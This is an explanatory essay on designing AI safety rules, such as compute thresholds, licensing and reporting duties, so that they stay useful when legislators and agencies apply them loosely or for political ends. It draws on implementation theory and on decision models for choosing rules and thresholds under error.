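# Designing AI safety policies that survive coarse and politicized implementation

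## What coarse and politicized implementation means for AI safety rules

AI safety policy consists of the laws and official rules that governments use to try to prevent large-scale harm from advanced artificial intelligence, such as help with building weapons, automated cyberattacks, or systems that escape their operators' control. Much of it begins as proposals from researchers, which tend to depend on carefully chosen numbers, timing and definitions. Legislators, agencies and campaigners then treat those details loosely. *Coarse implementation* means carrying out a policy with less precision than its designers assumed, in its numbers, definitions, timing or enforcement. *Politicized implementation* means carrying out, weakening or reversing a policy according to party or interest-group conflict rather than its stated purpose. The practical question is which policies remain useful under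 either.

Suppose a research group proposes that any company planning to train a model with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to measure training computation, must notify a government office sixty days ahead. The office would test whether the finished model could help someone make biological weapons, block release only if the model failed, and reset the threshold every year. A legislative committee keeps the threshold because it is easy to write down. It drops the yearly reset, which had started a dispute over delegated powers, and the testing laboratory, which cost money. Without a test, the bill requires approval for every model above the threshold. The agency that inherits the job has eleven staff and no right to inspect computing records, so it approves any model submitted with a completed form. Meanwhile, opponents campaign against "a licence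 to do maths", supporters reply that the law "stops killer AI", and the next majority exempts any company that describes its work as research. Five years later, the country has only an outdated threshold and a form, even though people had understandable reasons for each change.

### Compute thresholds, licensing and reporting

A *compute threshold* is an amount of training computation above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP, and President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 used 10^26. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes any threshold as a simple decision rule under which whoever exceeds a fixed value of some quantity gets more scrutiny. For the rule to work, the value has to be near the point where danger begins, someone has to be able to change it, and everyone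 has to count the quantity the same way.

The computation used to train a model can be hard to count. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), who would rather regulate large AI companies than individual models, ask whether the total should include computation spent generating artificial training data, and whether a run that crashes and restarts counts twice. Two states with the same computation threshold could answer these questions differently, and one state's law could then cover a model that the other's does not.

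A threshold is a *trigger*, the fact that brings a legal duty into force, and the duty itself must be specified separately. One such duty is *licensing*, which bars an activity until an authority has approved it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, lists pre-approvals and "release gate" regulation among the possible next steps for national rules tied to compute. A licensing authority needs a test that separates acceptable models from unacceptable ones, staff who can judge the results, and enough political support to refuse a large company. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a developer can estimate compute before training but can test a model only once it exists. A licence to release a model can therefore depend on its tested capabilities, but a licence to start training it cannot.

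A *reporting regime* is a rule that developers must tell an authority or the public about their models, safety practices or incidents; California's SB 53 is an example. Reporting is demanding to administer even though nobody has to approve anything. For incident reports alone, Bommasani and colleagues want the law to specify which events count, what a report must contain, who files it and who receives it, and they want staff to read the reports. If the criteria are too broad, important reports get lost among trivial ones. Some evidence also suggests that people under-report even when the law requires them to report, as with adverse reactions to vaccines.

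### Why lawmakers count computation

Training a model means running a great deal of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this takes. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) reports that one Nvidia A100 chip running for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, 10^26 FLOP would take roughly 44,000 such chips twelve weeks.

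Legislators worry about what a model can do, and compute is a stand-in for that. More compute predictably lowers a model's *loss*, a measure of its prediction errors, in a pattern researchers call scaling laws. Lower loss tends to bring greater capability. Greater capability tends to bring greater risk, because a more capable model is more useful to malicious users and more people come to rely on it. None of these three correlations is perfect, so Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

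They still favour a compute threshold for practical reasons. A cloud provider can check how much compute a training run uses without seeing the model's design. A company that cuts compute to stay under the threshold gets a weaker model if its methods stay the same, whereas it might adjust a benchmark score without giving up much. Cost also rises with compute. They estimated in 2024 that a run of 10^26 operations cost about $70 million and a run of 10^25 about $7 million, so a threshold that high spares universities and most start-ups. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, makes much the same case.

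Training compute has since become a weaker stand-in for risk. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that gives better answers when it computes for longer on a user's question, and a smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model could beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold that California legislators had just been debating. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the existing threshold regimes and found none that attaches a duty to *inference compute*, the computation spent on running a model after training. Heim and Koessler had expected the link between compute and risk to weaken only gradually, which now looks too optimistic. Their main recommendation holds up better because it relies less on compute. They would use compute as a first filter for choosing which models to examine, and let tests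 of the model decide most of what its developer must do. On their view, cruder measures should trigger lighter and more provisional duties.

### Missing dangerous models and catching harmless ones

Every trigger that relies on a stand-in misses some dangerous cases and catches some harmless ones. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), borrows an example from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer. Some people drive dangerously below 55 miles per hour and others drive safely above it, but a limit of 55 is far easier to obey and enforce than an instruction to drive safely. Lawyers call rules with these errors under-inclusive and over-inclusive. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) for outside audits of AI companies, uses the statistical terms false negatives and false positives.

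Moving a compute threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, a regulator needs a better measure or a second look at doubtful cases. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting technically knowledgeable officials grant quick exemptions, which requires having such officials. If the threshold stays fixed, both errors become more common, because cheaper computation brings ordinary firms over it and better algorithms let developers build capable models below it. LawAI expects any compute threshold to have both problems soon after it takes effect.

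The two errors also create different political pressures. A company that a rule covers needlessly knows immediately and can lobby against it, while the people harmed by a model the rule missed don't know they are affected until something goes wrong. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) makes the related observation that false positives erode a standard's credibility and build pressure to relax it, while false negatives let harm accumulate undetected. If that is right, political pressure will usually push a trigger towards missing dangerous models, at least until an accident creates pressure in the other direction.

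### Four distortions

**Simplification in drafting.** In 2011 Nevada passed the first American law on driverless cars. It defined artificial intelligence as the use of computers to make a machine "duplicate or mimic the behavior of human beings". According to LawAI, commentators soon noticed that the law's definitions covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance. The legislature had to repeal the law and write another. Specialists also make technical mistakes, as when Ball and Ramakrishnan give the threshold in a California bill as 10^26 floating-point operations *per second*. That is a speed, but the bill counted total operations. A statute with their wording would cover only those who owned at least about 320 billion A100 chips.

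**Application by an agency short of staff, data or authority.** Brundage and colleagues put the UK's AI Security Institute at over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, at substantially less. Even a well-funded agency has to take a developer's word for which side of a rule's threshold a model falls on if it cannot see computing records. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier New York AI rule as a warning that when companies alone decide whether a law covers them, many conclude that it does not.

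**Weakening or reversal after political change.** Executive Order 14110 required developers above its threshold to notify the government and share their safety test results. Heim and Koessler had judged this a sound use of a threshold. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, and a better-chosen threshold would not have prevented that. A government can get a similar result more quietly by leaving posts empty or declining to enforce a rule.

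**Simplification in public argument.** In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, presented a choice between using the cost and amount of computation to trigger rules and evaluating "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, objected to the backlash that followed. Regulators can do both if they use compute only to decide whose risks to evaluate, as Heim and Koessler would. But this two-stage filter is hard to explain in a speech, so voters and legislators end up judging a simplified version.

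All four differ from a policy that was wrong from the start. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, another of LawAI's cases, set royalties and copying limits for home digital recorders. Congress assumed that digital tape would become the standard household format, wrote detailed rules based on that assumption, and left recordings on computer hard drives outside the definition. When record companies sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the court applied the text as written and ruled that the law did not cover the device. The law was obsolete within six years, though no agency or later majority had distorted it.

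*A diagnostic framework for robust and micro-calibrated policy design* (Capano, 2026) separates weaknesses that a drafter can fix from those that depend on institutional conditions such as money, expertise and political backing. The two kinds need different remedies. On its account, poor design reliably prevents success, though good design does not guarantee it. This distinction is easy to abuse, since anyone whose policy fails would like to blame the people who carried it out. A reasonable test is whether the drafter could have foreseen the problem. If a proposal needs a fully staffed expert agency and its drafter had no reason to expect one, the shortage is a fault in the proposal.

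### Robustness, durability and adaptability

A *robust policy* performs acceptably across the range of ways it is likely to be implemented. A rule that would prevent nine-tenths of some harm under expert administration but almost none under a distracted agency is less robust than one that would prevent half under either. Capano defines robustness more broadly, as the capacity to keep delivering a policy's objectives across unpredictable conditions. In *Designing policy robustness*, Capano and Woo (2018) identify diversity, modularity and redundancy as features of robust policies. In an AI law, modularity might mean that the reporting duties survive if a court strikes down the licensing ones, and redundancy might mean a second trigger for models below the compute threshold.

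A rule is *durable* if it stays in force and *adaptable* if it is easy to correct. It can have either quality without being robust, and American export controls on supercomputers in the 1990s had a good deal of both. According to LawAI, the government defined a supercomputer by its speed and raised the threshold six times, from 195 million theoretical operations per second in 1991 to 85 billion by the end of 2000. By then buyers could link ordinary machines into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so no threshold would have worked. The measure stayed in force until 2006, and by LawAI's estimate it bore no significant relation to its purpose for nearly seven years.

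Officials had kept adjusting the value of a measure that needed replacing. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* argues for oversight systems that can detect when their instruments are failing, which requires more adaptability than the power to edit a number. Howlett and Ramesh (2022), in *Designing for adaptation*, go further and distinguish static robustness, where the means change and the goals stay fixed, from dynamic robustness, where both change.

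Durability and adaptability can also conflict. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* calls for definitions that regulators can update faster than anything fixed in statute. Regulators can act quickly: in October 2023 the US Commerce Department rewrote its controls on AI chips and had the new rule in force in under a week. But the power that lets a competent agency correct a threshold also lets a hostile successor raise it until it covers nobody. Fixing the threshold in statute makes both changes harder. Drafters have to choose between these risks however they write the rule, and which risk is greater depends on local politics. Not everyone accepts durability and adaptability as aims. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) denies both that lawmakers have a duty to shelter law from change and that fast-moving technology calls for fast lawmaking.

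### Kinds of evidence

Evidence on this is scattered, and much of it comes from outside AI. Theories of implementation explain why officials and legislators alter laws as they apply them, but a theory that could fit any outcome can't predict which one will occur. Formal models work out which rule is preferable given assumed error rates, so their conclusions are only about as reliable as those rates. Case histories of licensing in medicines and nuclear power trace cause and effect over decades, but there are few of them, and a drug changes far less than an AI model does.

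Statistical studies of thresholds in other fields can estimate how much avoidance occurs, for instance by measuring *bunching*, an excess of firms just below a threshold. It is harder to estimate how a law's design affects how long it lasts, because designs are not assigned at random, and a law with powerful supporters may get both a better text and a longer life. Measurements of training compute show how many models a given threshold covers and how quickly that count changes, but not whether those models are dangerous.

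Successive versions of a bill show exactly what its drafters cut, but their motive has to be inferred. AI laws in force provide the most direct evidence but also the least, since even the oldest have had only a few years to succeed or fail. Surveys and message experiments measure how people react to a description of a policy, usually just once and without an opponent's reply.

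## Theories of how laws change while being carried out

Political scientists began studying implementation as a separate subject in the early 1970s, after several American anti-poverty programmes had disappointed their supporters. Pressman and Wildavsky's *Implementation* (1973; third edition 1984) did most to start the field. It follows a federal jobs programme in one city, and many later theories began as objections to it.

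### Seventy clearances in Oakland

In 1966 the Economic Development Administration (EDA), a federal agency, announced about $23 million of public works for Oakland, California, and expected them to create some 3,000 jobs. The best-known project was a hangar and terminal, to be leased to a private company that would expand and hire minority workers. The prospects looked good, as O'Toole (2011) recalls in *The EDA in Oakland*, because the money was available, local officials favoured the plan and hardly anyone objected. Several years later the plan had produced almost nothing.

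Pressman and Wildavsky blamed the ordinary difficulty of getting many participants to agree. The EDA wanted growth, sound finances and jobs for people who often lacked the skills its projects required. The Department of Labor therefore had to provide training, and other aims brought in more bodies whose agreement the project needed. Pressman and Wildavsky counted 30 decision points, where work could not continue without an agreement, and 70 clearances, the separate agreements of individual participants at those points.

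Oakland's mayor, John Reading, disputed the verdict. He wrote to the New York Times that the port's new terminal and industrial park had created more than 5,000 jobs, about 40 per cent of them held by minority workers. Miernyk (1977), in *EDA and the Objectives of Regional Development Policy*, thought the dispute hard to settle because the regular employment figures covered the whole San Francisco–Oakland area. Miernyk also reports that the EDA had spent over $26 million on 53 projects in the city by the end of 1972, so some of the failure may have been delay. Delay would still matter for an AI law, since a compute threshold that takes effect three years late may already be out of date.

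### Persistence, packaging and bandwagons

Pressman and Wildavsky explained the result with a simple probability model. Suppose that a project needs all 70 clearances and that each succeeds independently with the same probability *p*. The chance of getting them all is *p*^70, which is 0.49 if *p* is 0.99 and 0.03 if *p* is 0.95. The project can therefore fail even if nobody opposes it. For a 90 per cent chance overall, each clearance would have to succeed 99.85 per cent of the time.

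The political scientist Elinor Bowen replied in 1982 that the same mathematics can give much better odds. One reason is persistence, since people who want a policy don't usually give up at the first refusal. If they ask again, and the second attempt also has a 95 per cent chance of success, a clearance fails only when both attempts fail, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0025. The chance of getting all 70 clearances is then 0.9975^70, or about 0.84. Another reason is packaging, which means settling several clearances in one negotiation. If there are ten packages and each succeeds with probability 0.95, the chance that all ten succeed is about 0.60, and one retry for each package raises it to 0.98.

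A bandwagon forms when early agreements make later participants more likely to agree. If the first ten each agree with probability 0.95 and the other sixty with probability 0.999, the probability that all seventy agree is about 0.56. Bowen also suggested reducing the policy so that it needs fewer clearances. This is risky for a safety law, because the part cut to avoid a fight may be the part that would have made the law effective.

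Bowen's tactics rest on assumptions. Asking again helps if the first refusal came from a missing document or a busy week, but not if it came from a settled objection. If half of all refusals are final, each clearance still fails with a probability of about 0.026 after a retry, and the overall probability of success falls from 0.84 to 0.16. Packaging gains nothing if a bundle of seven clearances is no more likely to be approved than all seven separately, since each bundle then passes with a probability of 0.95^7, or 0.70, and ten such bundles bring the overall probability back to 0.03. The bandwagon effect can also work in reverse, when one agency's refusal encourages others to refuse.

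Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, found no empirical basis for any of the probabilities and concluded that the original model fits only one special case of implementation. Alexander adds that success may require organisations to depend on one another, the opposite of what multiplying the probabilities would suggest. Hill and Hupe, in *Implementing Public Policy*, draw on Bowen to point out that the same officials deal with each other repeatedly. Because a refusal today can hurt them later, cooperation becomes more likely, and game theory may describe their behaviour better than probability theory.

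The model's numbers are therefore best treated as illustrations, but its main idea has some support. Sabatier (1986), in *Top-down and Bottom-up Approaches to Implementation Research*, compares two tasks of California's coastal commissions. The commissions had all the legal authority they needed to protect scenic views, but to give the public access to beaches they needed the cooperation of at least half a dozen other agencies. They did better at protecting views. Because the same commissions had both tasks, differences in their general competence can't easily explain the result. The comparison favours AI rules that one office can carry out alone. For example, a duty to send that office a safety report can fail at fewer points than a licence that also requires a laboratory's test result and a second department's consent.

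### Ambiguity and conflict

The clearance model does not account for the fact that people may not know what a policy requires or may not want it. *Synthesizing the Implementation Literature* (Matland, 1995) classifies policies by their ambiguity and conflict. Ambiguity is uncertainty about a policy's goals or the means of reaching them. Conflict is incompatibility between the goals or means that different people favour. Combining the two gives four types of implementation.

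| Ambiguity | Conflict | Type | What mainly decides the outcome | An AI example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Administrative | Whether the agency has enough money, staff and information | Notifying an office of training runs above a fixed compute threshold that nobody is fighting |
| Low | High | Political | Who has the power to compel or block compliance | The same threshold once companies campaign to raise it |
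| High | Low | Experimental | Local conditions and who takes part | A duty of "reasonable care" that companies and officials work out together |
| High | High | Symbolic | Which local coalition is stronger | A licence for "safe" models when nobody agrees what safe means |

Researchers have used Matland's grid mainly to interpret single cases. *Implementing Change in an Urban School District* examines a 2005 management reorganisation in Little Rock, Arkansas, through interviews and surveys of administrators, principals and teachers. It found, as Matland would expect, that success was directly related to the policy's ambiguity and conflict.

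The English health service's Vanguard programme paid local areas to try new ways of joining up hospital, community and social care. *Ambiguity and Conflict in Policy Implementation* (Coleman, Billings and colleagues, 2020) draws on the programme's documents and on interviews with people who ran or advised it nationally. The programme looked experimental at first, because national officials deliberately left the models of care vague, encouraged each area to choose its own measures of progress, and met little opposition. Then they narrowed the measures to such things as emergency admissions and hospital bed days, and made funding after the second year depend on improvement in them. Some areas had not yet set up the services meant to produce those improvements. Officials also promised to extend the programme across the country before anyone had defined a model to extend.

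Coleman and colleagues conclude that the goals conflicted from the start, because a programme can't easily produce a standard service while letting every area design its own. Observers had first placed the programme under low conflict, then reclassified it after trouble appeared. Researchers also mean different things by conflict. Coleman and colleagues count incompatible goals even where nobody is openly opposed, while Zahariadis and Exadaktylos (2016), who applied the grid to Greek higher education, write of "bitter conflict over goals". This leaves enough room for interpretation that a researcher can usually find a cell that fits the outcome. The grid is therefore more useful for asking in advance what a policy will depend on than for explaining the outcome afterwards.

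### Where AI rules fall in the grid

A numeric compute threshold has little ambiguity because a technical definition can settle most disputes about what to count. As long as complying with the duty above the threshold costs little, conflict is also low, and the outcome depends on practical matters such as whether officials can inspect computing records. Once compliance becomes expensive, the number is easy to lobby against, because a lobbyist can ask a legislator to change one digit and everyone can see whether the request succeeded. The threshold has then moved from administrative to political implementation, even though the wording of the law is the same.

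A duty to take "reasonable care" against catastrophic harm is a *standard*, meaning that courts or regulators decide case by case what it requires. A compute threshold is a *rule*, which fixes in advance what counts. Economists treat the choice between them largely as a matter of costs and errors. In the grid, reasonable care has high ambiguity. If developers, insurers and regulators broadly agree about the danger, they can learn by trial what care involves, and practice will differ between companies for a while. If they disagree, the strongest coalition around a particular court or agency will determine what the words mean there. The law may stay on the books while both sides claim it as a victory.

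Licensing is harder to place, because the duty to hold a licence can be clear ("no release without approval") while the grounds for refusing one are vague ("approval if the model is acceptably safe"). Conflict is nearly certain in either case, since every refusal affects a named company with a lot of money at stake. A licence with a fixed test and pass mark therefore belongs under political implementation, and one without them belongs under symbolic implementation. Licensing may look administrative for years if the agency approves everybody, but the first serious refusal will show that it isn't. Reporting duties give companies less to fight over and are the most likely of these policies to stay administrative, though that could change when a report embarrasses someone.

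Adding numbers to a vague duty can expose disagreement among its supporters. Matland saw that vagueness can help people reach agreement, because supporters with different aims can all read their own aim into the text, whereas precise wording lets them see what they stand to lose. In the grid's terms, a legislature that replaces "reasonable care" with a required test score may hope for administrative implementation and get political implementation instead, much as conflict came into the open in the Vanguard programme when officials narrowed its measures. Leaving the disagreement alone is also risky. Winter (1986), in *How Policy-Making Affects Implementation*, a study of disability pensions in Denmark, argues that failure becomes more likely when lawmakers leave goals vague and have not considered the alternatives and their consequences.

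### Front-line discretion

Even a clear policy with broad support depends on the people who apply it. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky (1980) studied teachers, police officers and other public employees who deal directly with citizens. These employees have more cases than they have time for and rules that don't fit every case, so they invent routines to manage the work. Those routines become, in effect, the policy that citizens receive.

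Hill and Hupe read Lipsky as describing people who had joined public service with some commitment to it but whose workload kept them from doing the job as they thought it should be done. They think it is a misreading to conclude, as readers often do, only that front-line staff are hard to control. Tighter instructions might help if the problem is disobedience, but they can make things worse if it is workload. An official with forty safety reports to read in a week will probably just check that every heading is present. Adding ten compulsory headings would only lengthen that checklist, and hiring two more readers would do more good.

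*Street Level Bureaucracy and the Corrupted World of Management* argues that Lipsky's analysis pays too little attention to managers, who also have a good deal of discretion. This objection is especially relevant to AI because, in an office with a few dozen specialists, the same senior people may write the guidance, read the reports and negotiate with the companies. Company employees also do much of the front-line work, such as deciding whether a strange episode counts as a reportable incident. A theory of AI regulation would have to include these employees, whose managers have an interest in what they decide.

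### Is local deviation a failure or a repair?

Researchers who studied such changes split into two schools. As Sabatier describes them, *top-down* researchers start with a decision, usually a statute, and ask how far officials and the people it targets acted as it required. *Bottom-up* researchers start with everyone who deals with a problem locally and ask what each is trying to achieve. Top-down researchers see a local departure from the statute as a shortfall, while bottom-up researchers may see it as a sensible adjustment.

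The best argument for the top-down view, which Hill and Hupe summarise from the British writers Brian Hogwood and Lewis Gunn, is that the people who make policy have been elected. An official who quietly stops enforcing an AI licence because it seems silly has overruled people whom voters can remove. The bottom-up reply is that legislators can't foresee every case, and that officials who follow a mistaken instruction exactly will do harm. Wildavsky moved some way towards this reply. In a chapter of a later edition of *Implementation*, he and the Italian scholar Giandomenico Majone describe implementation as evolution, in which making a policy and carrying it out continually affect each other. Hill and Hupe suspect that Majone's experience of Italy, with its rigid laws and flexible officials, influenced this view.

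Sabatier also offers evidence, though he was judging his own framework. He and Daniel Mazmanian had proposed six conditions for carrying out a law effectively. Three concern the law itself: clear and consistent objectives, a sound theory of cause and effect, and a legal structure that encourages compliance. The other three depend on what happens later: committed and skilful officials, continued political support, and no social or economic change large enough to undermine the policy. After more than twenty applications, Sabatier dropped the requirement for clear and consistent objectives, because hardly any programme had them even after ten years. The support of the implementing agency was the most consistently important condition.

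For anyone drafting an AI bill, that result suggests spending less effort perfecting the statement of purpose and more choosing who will administer the law. In six of the cases Sabatier reviewed, lawmakers were able to create a new institution to administer the law. He also found that some programmes first judged as failures, such as American aid for disadvantaged pupils, looked better after a decade in which deviations exposed faults and supporters used early evaluations to strengthen the law. Improving a law this way requires someone to stay involved after it passes. Eugene Bardach, another early writer on implementation, offered the California legislator Frank Lanterman as a model. As Hill and Hupe tell it, Lanterman followed a mental health reform after its passage, removing obstacles, influencing appointments and promoting further laws.

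Neither school can say in general whether a deviation is a failure or a repair, because the same act can be either. Suppose an AI office exempts a university's model that is just over the compute threshold. The exemption corrects an overly broad rule if staff examined the model and found it harmless, but it opens a gap if they had no time to examine it. Both cases would look identical in a register of decisions. A law can make them distinguishable by requiring the office to publish its reasons and by having each exemption expire, so that the office can renew justified exemptions and has to reconsider those it granted without examination.

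### From social programmes to a few large companies

Most of these theories come from programmes in which governments spent money or provided services through many local bodies, often for people with little power. An AI regulator instead faces a few companies that know more about the technology than it does and can hire lawyers, lobby legislators and threaten to move their business elsewhere.

Some of the differences help the regulator. Fewer clearances are needed, and if each has a 0.95 chance of success, the chance that all succeed is 0.77 for five clearances and 0.03 for seventy. Sabatier notes that American air pollution authorities were better at regulating emissions from cars than at reducing how much people drove. He attributes this to their greater understanding of, and control over, the factors involved. Part of that control surely came from dealing with a few manufacturers instead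 of millions of drivers, and frontier AI also has few developers. The comparison is weaker on understanding, because a car's emissions can be measured directly, while training compute is a much poorer indicator of a model's danger.

Other differences work against AI safety policy. A jobs programme still produces jobs if only half its projects work, but a safety rule that binds four out of five developers may miss the one whose model does the damage. The repeated dealings Bowen describes can also weaken enforcement, because an office that will soon need information only a company can provide has a reason to avoid a dispute with it now.

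Theories of implementation have advanced less than their age might suggest. Sabatier later wrote that theoretical work had largely stopped in the late 1980s and that attempts to revive it, including Matland's, had not succeeded. Hupe is less severe in *What Happens on the Ground* (2014) and thinks quantitative studies have largely settled how to handle the large number of variables, but still counts the relation between policy and politics, and the problem of several layers of government, as unsolved. Both questions matter directly for AI policy in a federal country, where a state may pass a law that national politicians want to displace.

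The literature is most useful for correcting the habit of treating everything after the decision as merely technical, which Hupe and Hill (2016) criticise in *And the rest is implementation*. AI proposals that specify a compute threshold to the exact power of ten but leave enforcement to "a competent authority" do the same. The theories also lead to predictions that could be checked once the agencies now administering AI laws have a longer record. The success of a reporting duty should depend mainly on the staff and information available to the office that receives the reports, while the success of a licence should depend mainly on whether that office is in a position to refuse a powerful company.

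## Models for choosing a rule that will be applied with error

Economists and decision theorists have studied a simplified version of the problem facing a drafter who expects other people to alter a rule. In their models, the drafter can describe the likely errors in advance and chooses the rule that does best once they occur. Few of these models concern AI, and most of the numbers below are invented, so the direction in which each kind of error shifts the best choice matters more than the exact answers.

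### Deciding what a law requires before or after the event

The choice between a rule, such as a compute threshold, and a standard, such as reasonable care, is partly about who pays to work out what the law requires, and when. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) compares a rule, for which the government does this expensive work once, before anyone acts, with a standard, which is cheaper to write. Under a standard, each company must pay for advice about what it probably means, and an adjudicator must work out its meaning when judging what a company did.

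The choice therefore depends on how often people will apply the law. Suppose a detailed rule on testing AI models costs $4 million more to write than a duty of reasonable care, and saves companies and officials $0.8 million each time they apply it. The rule recovers its extra cost after five applications. In general, a rule is cheaper if *na* > *c*, where *n* is the number of applications, *a* is the saving on each and *c* is the extra cost of writing it. Speed limits easily meet this condition because millions of drivers use them every day.

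Belfield says that only a few companies can carry out frontier AI training runs, and only once or twice a year. Such a low frequency favours a standard over a rule. Fast technical change strengthens the case for a standard, because only applications made before the rule goes out of date count. If four companies each train two frontier models a year, a rule that lasts a year is applied eight times, which is enough to make it worth writing, but a rule that lasts six months is applied only four times, which is too few.

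Kaplow's other main argument favors rules. People are more likely to comply with a law if they can easily find out what it requires before they act. This matters a great deal when harm is irreversible. A court may eventually decide that a company was careless to publish a model for anyone to download, but it can't recall the copies. Rules also leave companies less room for strategy. A company knows its own compliance costs best and can exaggerate them when a court is deciding what care was reasonable. Kaplow's comparison leaves this problem out because it assumes that everyone knows those costs.

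Writers on AI disagree about whether to start with rules or with broader principles. *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (2023) cites Kaplow and favours rules because AI is spreading through everyday life. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) would start with high-level principles, such as a duty to keep risks at an acceptable level, and move towards rules as good practice emerges. Differences in how many people each law would cover explain much of this disagreement. A law on everyday uses of AI would be applied a huge number of times, while Schuett and colleagues are writing about a handful of developers. The smaller number is the relevant one for compute thresholds and licences.

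The principles-based approach that Schuett and colleagues propose needs close supervision. They want regulators to have investigative powers and perhaps permanent desks in developers' offices, and they assume that officials who could not write detailed rules can still judge whether a company's practices are adequate. If officials can't, as is probable at an understaffed agency, companies will decide for themselves what "acceptable" means, and Schuett and colleagues think that developers' incentives don't match the public interest. Principles are therefore a risky choice for anyone expecting coarse implementation. Schuett and colleagues accept that a more rules-heavy approach might be preferable if their assumptions fail, and they think some duties could be rules already, including a list of the kinds of information that developers must report.

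Kaplow also separates timing from complexity. Schuett and colleagues count over- and under-inclusion among the usual faults of rules, but these faults come largely from simplicity. A rule can combine a compute threshold with a test score and an exemption for research, and a busy court can apply a standard crudely by treating every large model as dangerous. So a legislature worried about covering harmless models can add a condition to its rule without turning it into a standard. The condition costs money to draft and gives lobbyists one more thing to change.

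### How strong to make a policy with uncertain effects

Once a legislature has chosen a rule, it has to decide how demanding to make it. In *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, Brainard (1967) showed that a policymaker who is unsure how strongly a policy will work should generally use less of it. A Banque de France article illustrates this with a remark by the American central banker Jerome Powell that someone unsure of a medicine's potency should start with a smaller dose.

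Let *u* be the strength of the policy and *y* the result the policymaker wants. The actual result is *bu*, where *b* is the effect of each unit of policy. The policymaker knows only that *b* has an average of *m* and a variance of *s*², and regards the harm from missing the target as the square of the distance, (*bu* − *y*)². The average harm is then

(*mu* − *y*)² + *s*²*u*².

The first term measures how far the policy misses on average. The second measures the unpredictability of the result, which grows as the policy gets stronger. To find the minimum, set the derivative with respect to *u* to zero:

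2*m*(*mu* − *y*) + 2*s*²*u* = 0, so *u* = *my*/(*m*² + *s*²).

If *m* is 1 and *s* is 0.5, the best setting is *y*/1.25, or 0.8*y*. A policymaker who ignored the uncertainty would choose *u* = *y*, which has an expected harm of 0.25*y*², compared with 0.20*y*² at 0.8*y*. The milder policy misses slightly on average, but large misses are less likely.

For an AI law, *u* might be the strictness of the required safety testing, and *b* the share of that strictness left after an agency applies the law. The average share may well be below one. If it is 0.5 and *s* is 0.25, the formula gives 1.6*y*. A drafter should then ask for more than the result wanted, because some dilution is expected, but for less than the 2*y* that would exactly offset the dilution if its size were certain.

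Later economists found enough exceptions that nobody should treat caution as a general rule. According to Alan Blinder, an economist and former central banker, Brainard's advice was to work out the right policy as if there were no uncertainty "and then do less", but Blinder admitted that the result is not robust. *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, extended Brainard's model to several periods and several variables. In its model of the Australian economy, uncertainty made the best response to most types of shock stronger, mainly because policymakers didn't know how long a shock would last. A mild first response to an AI danger could likewise lead to greater harm if the danger persists or spreads once it appears.

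Caution can also fail because other people expect it. Dupraz and colleagues (2023), whose work the Banque de France article explains, consider a central bank known to respond cautiously to inflation. Firms expect higher inflation and raise their prices, which pushes inflation up. In the simplest version of their model, the bank ends up raising interest rates as much as it would have without caution, but inflation is further from its target. An AI office known for never refusing a licence might have a similar problem if developers planned their releases expecting approval.

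### Setting a threshold when one mistake costs more

Brainard's result depends on errors that grow with the strength of the policy. Errors in setting a compute threshold may not, since a committee that likes round numbers might move a request for 10^25 or 10^26 by much the same factor. If the error is the same size whatever the drafter requests, and mistakes in both directions are equally harmful, the best request is the ideal value. If mistakes in one direction are more harmful, the best request differs from the ideal value.

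Suppose the ideal threshold is 10^26 FLOP, and the legislature adopts the requested threshold with a random error. Measured in orders of magnitude, the error is normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the adopted threshold will be within a factor of 3.2 of the request about two-thirds of the time. Each order of magnitude above the ideal causes four units of harm because dangerous models escape the law, while each order of magnitude below it causes one unit because harmless models get unnecessary attention.

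Let *p* be the probability that the adopted threshold ends up above the ideal. Lowering the request by a tiny amount saves four times that amount if the threshold would have been too high, and costs one times that amount if it would have been too low. The drafter should keep lowering the request as long as 4*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, and stop when

4*p* = 1 − *p*, so *p* = 0.2.

In a normal distribution, 20 per cent of outcomes are more than 0.84 standard deviations above the average. The drafter should therefore set the request 0.84 × 0.5 = 0.42 orders of magnitude below the ideal threshold of 10^26 FLOP. That is a factor of about 2.6, which makes the request roughly 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The expected harm is then 0.70 units, compared with 1.00 if the drafter asks for exactly 10^26. Retailers use the same calculation to decide how many newspapers to stock when an unsold copy and a missed sale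 have different costs.

The answer depends heavily on the ratio of harm between the two errors. If they are equally harmful, the margin disappears. If a threshold that is too high is nine times as harmful as one that is too low, *p* falls to 0.1 and the request should be lower than the ideal by a factor of 4.4. Someone who thinks that needless regulation is four times worse than a missed model should ask for 2.6 times more than the ideal. With the original ratio but a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, the request should be lower than the ideal by a factor of 6.9. The calculation cannot settle which ratio is right, but each side must state its ratio to use it.

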